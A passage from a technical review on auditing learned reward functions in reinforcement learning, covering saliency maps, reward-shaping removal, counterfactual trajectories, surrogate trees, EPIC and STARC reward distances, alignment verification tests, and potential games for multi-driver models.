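| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The occlusion maps did not predict which learned reward would hold up better, even if some of the differences in these returns are due to chance in training. In Seaquest, where the map looked worrying, the learned reward's policy earned 41% as much as the true reward's policy with the score shown and 58% as much with it hidden. In Breakout, where the map looked fine, the figure fell from 39% to 35% when the score was hidden. Chance is hard to rule out because the table has no error bars, and because hiding the score also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, which does not depend on the display.

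Michaud and colleagues explain that these techniques treat every change in output as equally important, while a policy depends only on how the outputs compare. Doubling the merging driver's two costs of 7 and 8 changes the outputs a lot but not her best option. Raising the first from 7 to 8.1 is a much smaller change, but it reverses her choice. Shaping causes the same problem, since it changes the gradients but not the best policy. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones.

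A map of a single transition also leaves out what happens next. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of attribution techniques generally in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*. Such techniques have mostly scored inputs at one point in time, and the paper introduces others meant for sequential decisions. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have applied saliency to reinforcement learning agents' policies mainly for exploratory analysis, and only two earlier studies had moved towards a systematic, quantitative analysis.

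### Robot arms and named inputs

A saliency map is easier to interpret when each input has a name. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated robots. The networks' inputs were quantities such as joint angles, velocities and distances. One robot had to reach a target with its arm, one had to feed a patient with a spoon, and one had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A program compared pairs of trajectories using the true reward, and the networks learned from 52,326 such comparisons.

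The networks predicted unseen comparisons very well, and the policies trained on them were mostly terrible:

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the good policy did (45.0 against 3.4 in total for reaching), so policy training was not at fault.

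In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The saliency map showed a slight positive derivative for the joints' angular velocity, which is not part of the true reward. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the network had learned this correlation. Even a slight derivative can have a large effect on the reward if the input can become large. For example, if each unit of velocity added 0.1 to the reward, a velocity of 100 would add 10. Tien and colleagues therefore drew a second map showing how much each input varied while the trained policy was running, and the velocities covered a huge range.

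Needing this second map is a problem for anyone who hopes to audit a reward before training a policy on it. Without the map, the velocity is one small positive number among many. To know that the velocity matters, the analyst has to know where the policy will go, and the direct way to find out is to train the policy.

The feeding robot's network had a different fault. It had learned to reward a low signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of a low absolute distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face and even behind the head. In the training data the spoon nearly always came from the front, where the two quantities and their derivatives are equal, so saliency maps drawn only for those positions would look the same for the right and wrong rewards. Testing a single counterfactual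 input with the spoon behind the head would reveal the difference.

Tien and colleagues tested part of their diagnosis by removing inputs. The reaching policy improved greatly without the joint angles and velocities. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, as expected if its fault lay in a quantity the reward needs.

The saliency maps also did not show that an important input was missing. When the feeding network had no information about the food, it produced a policy that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. This policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network had all the relevant information. Saliency showed that the network put too much weight on the inputs it did have, including a joint angle that had no bearing on the true reward. A map like this can suggest that something is wrong, but it can't identify the missing food information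 because it covers only the inputs the network receives.

In this study, as in the Atari one, the researchers knew the true reward, and Tien and colleagues had also seen the arm spin. Saliency gave them a convincing explanation of a failure they already knew about. These experiments do not show whether someone with only the network and the saliency map would have noticed the failure.

### Removing the potential before looking

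If shaping clutters the picture, an analyst can try to take it out first. Jenner and Gleave proposed this in reply to Michaud and colleagues. They search among the shaped versions of the learned reward for the one that is easiest to read, and plot that instead. The search adds a potential Φ with adjustable parameters θ and solves

minimise over θ: J(r′), where r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ_θ(s′) − Φ_θ(s)

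The learned reward r stays fixed. J measures how hard r′ is to read, and Jenner and Gleave try two versions of it:

- For sparsity, J is the average size of the reward, |r′|, over a set of transitions. A reader can then ignore the many transitions where the reward is close to zero.
- For smoothness, J is the average size of the change in r′ from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow a trend.

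They also try replacing each size x with log(1 + x), which favours a few large values over many small ones. The search uses gradient descent on θ and needs only the outputs of r, so it works for any reward model.

The example with A, B and the goal G shows what the sparsity search does. The agent has four possible moves, counting waiting at A and waiting at B. The shaped rewards for these moves were 4.5, −4, 0 and −0.5, and their sizes add up to 9. Undoing the shaping gives back the original reward of 1 for entering G, for a total of 1. If we instead shape the original reward with potentials of 0.9 at A and 1 at B, both moves towards the goal get 0, waiting at A gets −0.09 and waiting at B gets −0.1, for a total of only 0.19. A reader would think from the original reward that the agent wants to reach the goal, but from this one that it dislikes waiting. The behaviour is the same under both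 rewards, so it gives no reason to prefer either description. The search favours the second because it scores lower on J, the measure the analyst chose.

Jenner and Gleave's results look more natural, probably because in a larger grid, small penalties for every wasted move would add up to more than a single reward at the goal. In their first grid, of 10 × 10 squares, the true reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with three different potentials, one of them random, and each time the search recovered something close to the single rewarded square. In their second grid, the true reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal, and the search recovered a similar pattern even though that reward is not sparse.

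They then applied the method to rewards that networks had learned in the same two grids, some from preference comparisons and some by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This made the goal somewhat more visible in the rewards learned from preferences, but the plots were still noisy and hard to understand. The rewards learned by the adversarial method differed even more from the true rewards, and no potential could remove the difference.

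If the learned rewards had been the true reward plus a complicated potential, the search should have been able to simplify them, as it did with the random potential. Jenner and Gleave conclude from this failure that both algorithms had learned something else. This matters particularly for the adversarial method, because its second network is supposed to absorb the shaping.

The mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, has infinitely many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during expert runs. The method worked better on learned rewards in this task. In one case, the simulated judge's preferences reflected progress towards the goal as well as success, as a person's might. The reward learned from these preferences was much simpler after the search removed a potential, though some noise remained. In simpler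 tests, the same search had removed all the noise-free shaping, so they think the remaining noise probably reflects the errors in the learned reward fairly accurately.

However, the plots cover only expert runs, and the robot arms show that a reward can look right on those runs and be badly wrong elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave also judge readability from their plots, without testing readers. They point out that equivalent rewards can differ in how hard they are to optimise, so in practice a training algorithm may produce different policies from the network and its simplified version.

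### Comparing two trajectories

An entire reward function can be plotted only in small worlds. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert explain a reward with examples instead. Each example shows two short trajectories that start in the same state, and the average reward the network gives each one. One trajectory comes from a policy trained on the network, and the other shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving towards the next lane, a person can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

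Some pairs are much more helpful than others, so Wehner and colleagues score them on six criteria:

| Criterion | What a good pair has |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | Trajectories that are otherwise similar |
| Diversity | Little resemblance to earlier pairs |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | A counterfactual that scores well, as a trained policy's behaviour would |
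| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The quality of a pair is a weighted sum of the six, and a version of Monte Carlo tree search looks for the best pair. It builds a tree of possible action sequences from a state in the original trajectory. In each round, it picks a promising branch, extends it by one action, finishes the trajectory with random actions, and uses the quality of the result to update its estimates for the branches that led there. After ten rounds, it commits to the best action and starts again from the next state. It repeats this for every possible starting state in the original trajectory and keeps the best pair.

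The experiment used a grid representing a burning building, where the agent has to rescue seven people and fight the fire. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced the reward from 1,000 expert trajectories. Wehner and colleagues then trained a second network as a stand-in for a human reader. They trained it on 800 pairs of trajectories with their rewards, described by 46 hand-made features such as the time spent using an item. The network then had to predict the rewards of unseen trajectories and the difference in reward within each unseen pair.

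The stand-in learned far more from the tree search's pairs than from random pairs, and also more than from pairs made by a simpler method, which deviates from the original for a few steps and then follows the policy. Each tree-search pair took about 15 seconds to produce, compared with 5.5 seconds for the simpler method and 0.04 seconds for a random pair. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was still at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. This may be partly because the reward often gave different scores to situations that looked alike, and a short list of examples cannot explain such a function well.

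The study used a neural network in place of human participants, which is an odd substitute. Validity was most strongly linked to how much the network learned, while a preference for short trajectories made almost no difference. Wehner and colleagues warn against concluding that people would not benefit from shorter trajectories, since a network can process dozens of features at once and a person cannot. They also tested only one learned reward in one environment.

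The six criteria do not address a problem that shaping causes for these pairs. The two trajectories start in the same state but can end in different ones. With the shaped reward for A, B and G, an analyst who compared a move to B with a wait at A would see 4.5 against 0 and conclude that the agent values being at B. This could easily have happened in the burning building, because the learned reward there depended on actions as well as states, and adversarial training cannot separate such a reward from shaping. Requiring both trajectories to end in the same state after the same number of steps would largely prevent the problem. Another remedy is to simplify the reward first with Jenner and Gleave's method.

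Later work on robots has used such comparisons to repair rewards as well as explain them. *CREStE* (2025) trains a network that turns a robot's camera view into an overhead map of rewards. Where the learned policy and the expert's disagree, the system generates alternative routes from the same start to the same goal and asks an operator which of them show unwanted behaviour. It then retrains the reward network on the answers. The operator only has to recognise bad routes, which is much easier than working out what the network has learned, but she gets no general statement of what was wrong.

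### Fitting a simple model to the network

In 2019, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos instead fitted a decision tree to a given reward function, an approach that Michaud and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the gap is under 8 m and whether the car is braking, and predicts a reward from the results. The tree is a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that imitates another.

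They used the tree to rank the features by importance across all states. For a single state they used LIME, a general technique that varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple formula to the outputs. If the two rankings agreed well, they trusted the features as an explanation.

Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified model may omit the fault an auditor is looking for. This could happen in their own gridworld, where the network rewards the absence of a goal. In ordinary play, the goal is invisible exactly when the agent is standing on it. If an analyst recorded ordinary transitions and fitted a tree whose features included "the agent is standing on the goal", that feature alone would predict the network's output almost perfectly. The resulting one-question tree would express the intended rule instead of the network's actual one. Agreement between the two rankings would not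 reveal the error, since both depend on the features and situations the analyst supplied.

A tree can also omit a fault because the fault is rare. Suppose the network's reward is 10 too high in one of every thousand recorded situations. A question that separates those situations from the rest would lower the tree's mean squared error by about 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. A question that separates 30% of the situations, whose rewards differ from the others by 2, would lower it by 0.3 × 0.7 × 2² = 0.84. A tree small enough to read has few questions, and they will be of the second kind. Training a policy on the network makes such a fault more likely to show up, because it pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, however rare it was in the recordings.

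This makes a surrogate riskier for a reward than for a policy, where it is a common tool (Saulières lists 17 works that fit decision trees to policies). A tree that misrepresents a policy in one situation out of a thousand is wrong about what the agent does in that situation, whereas the same error about a reward may make the tree wrong about where the agent will spend all its time. An analyst can reduce the risk by also comparing the tree with the network in situations that a policy trained on the network visits. Jenner and Gleave's simplified reward avoids the problem because it is equivalent to the network everywhere, as does a tree trained as the reward itself, because there is no separate network to misrepresent.

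### Looking for a fault that nobody has pointed out

To test inspection fairly, researchers could plant a fault and see whether an analyst finds it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks that would suit such a test. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water reliably indicates success, but the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

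Chen and colleagues judged the learned rewards by the returns of policies trained on them, without inspecting the networks. In a task with a strip of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Their own method, which picks the most informative comparisons and arranges the chosen trajectories in a single ranking, averaged 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97. They attribute the differences mainly to how many of the five runs learned the misleading cue. (The statistical evidence for their method's advantage across the tasks is modest.)

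Because the runs can learn different rules, an analyst has to check each network. Researchers could also use this variation to run a blind trial. They could give analysts a mixture of networks, only some of which had learned the cue, without training any policies for them to watch. They could then count how often saliency maps, simplified rewards or pairs of trajectories helped the analysts correctly identify whether a network had learned the cue.

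## How can a learned objective be tested against the intended one?

An analyst can test a reward network without looking inside it. She can train a policy on it, or compare its outputs with those of a reward she trusts or with a person's judgements. These tests work for any reward that a computer can evaluate.

### Training a policy and watching it

The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). If a car driven by such a policy merges badly, its behaviour doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or the training failed.

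When a policy trained on a learned reward behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the optimiser may have failed to find a better policy. An analyst who already has a good policy can sometimes tell which by scoring both policies on the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did with their robot arms. If the bad policy scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the good policy scores higher, the optimiser failed to find it, although the reward may still have other faults. But people often learn a reward because they have no good policy for the task.

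Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because an agent can act well under a wrong reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. They also describe two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best route when the agent always moves as intended. On a slippery floor, the best policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which has a penalty of 4. Watching agents only on a dry floor would not reveal this difference.

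A poor learned reward can also pass the test if the analyst evaluates only the policy trained alongside it. Gleave and colleagues tested such a policy in a maze, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Its average true return was −5.05, about the same as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. When they trained a new policy from scratch on the finished learned reward, its return was −30.7.

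Comparing two rewards' values directly avoids training a policy, but the obvious ways of doing so are misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, however much it changes the values. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that have nearly identical values but rank policies in opposite order. A useful distance has to ignore both scale and potential shaping.

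### A distance that ignores shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form, a step called canonicalisation:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·m̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for every move out of s by 1. It also lowers m(s) by 1, and because the formula subtracts m(s), the two changes cancel. The other two terms cancel the remaining effects of shaping in the same way.

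We can check this on the agent that moves from A to B to the goal G, with γ = 0.9 and all three states equally likely in the averages. Under the original reward, m is 0 for A and G and 0.33 for B, and m̄ is 0.11. The move from B to G becomes 1 + 0 − 0.33 − 0.10 = 0.57. Under the shaped reward, m is 1.5 for A and G and −3.17 for B, and m̄ is −0.056. The same move again becomes −4 + 1.35 + 3.17 + 0.05 = 0.57.

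| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Move from B to G | 1 | −4 | 0.57 |
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Wait at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.13 |

The averages include jumps that the agent cannot make, such as from G back to A. They can include these jumps because a network outputs a number for any pair of states.

The second step is to draw many transitions from some distribution, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The EPIC distance is

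D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, canonicalisation (the step that removes shaping) only subtracts a constant, so the analyst can correlate the raw outputs. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare a reward based on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, with a reward for reaching a goal.

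Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, meaning the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16·K·‖r‖·D / (1 − γ)

‖r‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K measures how much more often any given transition occurs under the two best policies than in the coverage distribution. K is at least 1, and it is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the policies make often.

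The bound is loose. If every reward is either +1 or −1, two policies' returns can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ). Even with K = 1, the bound is below this maximum only if D is less than 1/8, which requires a correlation above about 0.97. For most learned rewards, the reason to use EPIC is therefore that it predicts performance in experiments.

### Which transitions to compare

The main experiment used the maze, where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues compared several learned rewards with the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a reward called Mirage to defeat distance measures. It equals the true reward except near one spot away from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

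| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
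| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The choice of distribution hardly mattered for the four learned rewards. Their distances kept the same order in every column and correctly separated the rewards that produced good policies from those that did not, even in the new maze.

Mirage is the exception. On the expert's transitions, it is estimated to be as close to the true reward as the true reward is to itself, yet a policy trained on Mirage is among the worst in the table. The expert never goes near the false goal, and the random policy rarely gets round the wall to reach it. The mixture reveals the fault because it often follows the expert round the wall and then strays from the expert's path.

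Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test, including rollouts, gives information only about the transitions it covers. They recommend covering all plausible transitions without wasting samples on impossible ones. This is sensible, but the analyst has to judge which transitions are plausible before she knows where the learned reward is wrong. Training a policy on that reward tends to lead it to those errors, so the policy's transitions are an obvious addition to the ones tested. However, this requires training a policy, which EPIC was meant to make unnecessary.

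### Bounds in both directions

EPIC is designed to ignore how the environment works so that its guarantee also covers environments nobody has tried. As a result, it can treat rewards as different when the difference doesn't matter. On the wet road, for example, rewards of −3 and −1 for the two equally likely gaps are equivalent to −1,002 and +998, because both pairs average −2, but EPIC does not remove this difference. The size ‖r‖ in its bound is also much larger for the second pair, although the driver has no more at stake.

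Skalse and colleagues use the environment's dynamics to remove both shaping and redistribution among next states. Their STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison) are a family of distances with three steps: convert each reward to a standard form, divide it by its overall size, and measure how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π and compute

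c(s, a) = expected value of [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected total reward from following π from s onwards. This quantity is known as the advantage: how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. If π is "always wait" in the example with A, B and G, the shaped reward gives V(B) = −5 and V(A) = V(G) = 0. Moving from B to G then scores −4 + 0 + 5 = 1, moving from A to B scores 4.5 − 4.5 − 0 = 0, and waiting scores 0 in both places. These are the original rewards.

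A STARC distance d between a true and a learned reward comes with a guarantee. If an optimiser moves from any policy to one that the learned reward rates at least as high, then

true reward lost ≤ U · (best possible true return − worst possible true return) · d

for some constant U. EPIC's original theorem covers only the two best policies, whereas this one covers any step that the learned reward approves, so it still applies when the optimiser stops early. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with another constant, so a large distance guarantees that some step approved by the learned reward does real harm. They show that any measure with both properties can differ from a STARC metric only by bounded factors.

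One experiment tested how well distances between reward functions predict regret, using 49,152 generated pairs of rewards for random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same kind of norm. Changing the norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052. The choice of norm can therefore matter more than the choice between the two methods.

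Most neural rewards are defined over continuous states, so the analyst has to estimate V and the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm reaching for a target. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, and Skalse and colleagues say the method is still good for ranking rewards. However, an analyst who measured 0.90 could not tell that the reward was equivalent to the true one. The proofs assume finitely many states and a single agent. A distance for games would also have to ignore terms like the 10·x₂² in driver 1's cost, which have no effect on the equilibrium.

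### When there is no true reward to compare with

All these distances need a reference reward. Researchers have one in a benchmark because they wrote it themselves, but nobody has one for a human driver.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways round this. One is to build an expensive stand-in for the true reward once, from a large set of human data, and compare more cheaply learned rewards with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. The weak point is that the 0.05 has to be established separately.

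Another test is to train many reward functions with different methods or data and see which ones cluster together, because a larger cluster is thought more likely to be right. This works if the methods make different mistakes. But if still water indicates success in all the recordings, every method may learn to reward still water, and the largest cluster will be wrong.

### A short examination

A person who can't write down her reward can often still say which of two merges is better. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask how few such comparisons are enough to decide whether an agent's values are acceptable. They call an agent ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its policy earns at most ε less than the best policy under the person's reward. With ε = 0, the agent's policy must be optimal under her reward.

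Suppose the intended merging cost has weights of 1, 4 and 40, and the examiner asks whether it is better to brake and keep a 20 m gap or to hold speed with a 5 m gap. The right answer is to brake, since the costs are 7 and 8. An agent with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ gives this answer only if

w₁ + w₂ + w₃/20 < w₃/5, which means w₁ + w₂ < 0.15·w₃

An agent with weights of 1, 4 and 30 answers the question wrongly, because 5 is more than 4.5. Each question divides the possible weights into two groups, and a well-chosen set of questions leaves only weights whose best policies are also best for the person. Many questions are redundant, and linear programming removes them. In a small grid with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two questions were enough. One checked that the agent preferred finishing to walking further, and the other that it preferred walking on the ground to walking through water.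 The test can be this short because it only has to show whether the weights are acceptable, without finding out what they are.

The guarantee requires that the agent act optimally for some reward, and that this reward be a weighted sum of features that the agent and the examiner share. If the examiner can only ask which action the agent would take in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because an agent that chooses partly at random may answer differently the next time. Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can determine whether an agent is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the reward isn't linear. But each test requires building a custom environment and observing the agent's complete optimal policy in it.

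Approximate versions of the test were tried in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, one version classified every reward correctly using six questions selected from 100 comparisons. In a small pilot with real people's judgements, accuracy was 72%.

A few answers can settle the rest only if the reward is linear in shared features, and a neural reward generally isn't. Brown and colleagues note that the shared features can come from a network's last hidden layer, but the examiner would then have to know which combination of those features expresses her own values. Without shared features, a correct answer is evidence only about the two trajectories being compared. The network from Michaud and colleagues' grid, which rewarded the absence of a goal block, would pass any test made up of ordinary play.

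### Checking the reasons as well as the answers

An examiner learns more from each question if she can also see which features the reward depends on. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car trained on data in which dogs always appear with a person. The car should stop for pedestrians or dogs, but a reward for stopping only for pedestrians with dogs fits the data just as well. Both rewards give the same score to a scene with a pedestrian and a dog. If the examiner could see how much each feature contributes, she would notice the low weight on dogs and know that something was wrong, without having to think of testing a scene with a dog on its own.

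The REVEALE system starts from ranked pairs of trajectories and fits a reward function to the rankings. It then shows an examiner the reward at selected states from the data, along with the reward's gradient or another measure of each feature's influence. If she rejects an explanation, the system shows her one from another reward function that fits the data, and she chooses the one closer to the right reasoning. The system then refits the reward function to the rankings of both trajectories and explanations. When the reward function is a neural network, the loss for a ranked pair of explanations has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the distance between explanations in place of the cost.

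In the tests, features that had always occurred together in training no longer did. The table shows the average penalty of policies trained on each reward in three of the five tasks, where lower is better. The reward was a neural network in the road navigation task and linear in the other two.

| Task | Ranked trajectories only | With ranked gradients | With ranked saliency maps | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
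| Stopping for people and dogs | 4.19 | 2.01 | 15.6 | 2.00 |
| Avoiding lava absent from the training data | 7.72 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| Road navigation | 6.20 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 3.58 |

The worst case in road navigation improved even more than the average, with its penalty falling from 24.0 to 4.7. More trajectories would not have had the same effect. The ordinary method's accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for networks, because further data from the same source had the same gaps.

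The saliency maps worked badly for the dogs because they show only the size of each derivative. They show an examiner that dogs affect the reward, but not whether the car is rewarded or penalised for stopping. The resulting policy was much worse than one trained without explanations.

The two tasks with networks are better evidence than the linear ones. The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, so an examiner who can supply the correct explanation has supplied the reward, as Mahmud and colleagues prove. In the network task that involved collecting coins, the average reward rose from 0 to 29.11, out of a possible 29.34. But training each network took 256 ranked pairs of explanations, the analysis assumes that every ranking is correct, and Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. Since shaping alters gradients, an examiner could also reject a good reward because its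 explanations looked odd.

### Do people understand the explanations?

An examiner can check a system's reasons only if she understands the explanation she is shown. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose a way to measure this understanding for linear rewards. After seeing an explanation, a participant describes in her own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the best of several trajectories, and demonstrates what she thinks the robot should do.

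Sanneman and Shah score the first two tasks by how much a participant's answer overlaps with the true cost. The merging cost has three features and three rankings between their weights, six items in all. A participant who mentions only speed error and gap, and says that gap has the larger weight, has three of the six right and nothing wrong, for a score of 0.5. The score for the demonstration is 1 minus the fraction of the best possible reward that the participant loses. The two kinds of score can differ, since someone may know every weight and still be unable to work out the best route. Sanneman and Shah expected lists of features to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour in complicated ones.

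Mental effort matters too, because a person who gets too much information may take in only part of it. A later experiment, by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, varied the amount of detail in explanations. Their method groups situations with similar rewards and describes each group instead of each situation. An explanation of the merging cost might divide gaps into "dangerous", "tight" and "comfortable". Three groups convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, about the gap, whereas ten would convey up to 3.3 bits and predict the cost better. The method chooses the groups to maximise

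information about the reward − β · information about the situation

where a larger β produces fewer, coarser groups.

Participants saw such explanations for a grid navigation task and a task of collecting coloured samples, and reported their effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. In both tasks, more detailed explanations were associated with more effort, and explanations that predicted the reward more accurately were associated with a better grasp of which features mattered. More accurate explanations were also associated with a better grasp of which behaviour would be rewarded, but only in the grid task. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated pictures in the colour task may explain this difference, and conclude that designers must take care in displaying such groups.

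The participants were learning about the reward, which is easier than auditing it. An auditor needs to notice where the reward differs from what she wants, and grouping can hide those differences. If a network mistakenly gives a few 6 m gaps a very high reward, grouping them under a label like "tight" averages them with hundreds of ordinary gaps. The explanation is then easier to read and still predicts the reward well on average, but the auditor cannot find the mistake.

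## Can domain knowledge keep the parameters meaningful?

An analyst can also build meaning into a model before training it, which leaves less to explain afterwards. In the main design of this kind, people write the cost terms and a neural network predicts their weights from the situation. For the merging driver, the cost becomes

c = w₁(z)·(speed error)² + w₂(z)·(acceleration)² + w₃(z)/gap

where z stands for everything the network receives, such as the recent tracks of nearby cars and a map of the junction. The network might output weights of 1, 4 and 40 on a quiet road and 1, 6 and 90 in dense traffic. Its own parameters mean as little as those of any other network, but they can affect the predicted driving only through three numbers whose meaning people chose. Within a scene, a reader can use those numbers as exchange rates. It is less clear that they still describe the driver.

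### One function for several drivers

When drivers interact, the weights predict behaviour only after someone solves the game, and training has to solve it again for every recorded scene. A potential game makes this cheaper. Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, define it by a single function P, the same for all players. Whenever one player changes her action, P changes by exactly as much as her own objective does. At a minimum of P, no player can lower P alone, so none can lower her own cost either, and the minimum is a Nash equilibrium. (P has nothing to do with the potential Φ in reward shaping.)

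The game between two drivers choosing speeds is a potential game if both care equally about matching speeds, with w = v:

P = (x₁ − g)² + (x₂ − h)² + w(x₁ − x₂)²

For preferred speeds of 0 and 4 and w = 0.5, P is lowest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the equilibrium found earlier. P includes the interaction once, but the sum J₁ + J₂ includes it twice, so minimising the sum would give the speeds of cooperating drivers, 1.33 and 2.67.

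Geiger and Straehle let each agent's objective contain a term shared by all agents, a term for the agent's own movement, and a term that depends only on the other agents. The last term does not appear in P, like the 10·x₂² term that made driver 1 dislike fast neighbours without changing her behaviour.

*Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (Diehl, Klosek and colleagues, 2023) uses interaction costs between pairs of agents, and both members of a pair must have the same one. Two drivers can still differ in how much they care about matching, because scaling a driver's whole cost doesn't change his behaviour. Suppose w = 0.5 and v = 0.25, so driver 2 cares half as much about matching. Doubling J₂ raises his interaction weight to 0.5 and the weight on his own preferred speed from 1 to 2, and the game then has a potential. Diehl and colleagues similarly suggest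 modelling an assertive driver with a high weight on reaching the goal. Because the design requires equal interaction weights, they don't show that two drivers are equally considerate, and any comparison between drivers has to use the ratios of weights within each driver's cost.

Rescaling doesn't always work. If driver 2 ignores driver 1, driver 2's weight is zero, and rescaling can't raise it to 0.5. If three cars on a roundabout each give the car in front twice as much weight as the car behind, rescaling to match two of the pairs leaves the third unequal. A potential of this kind also can't describe a chase, in which one agent wants to be close and the other wants to get away. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, call the structure powerful but restrictive, and Diehl and colleagues list equal preferences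 for avoiding collisions among the limitations of their own work.

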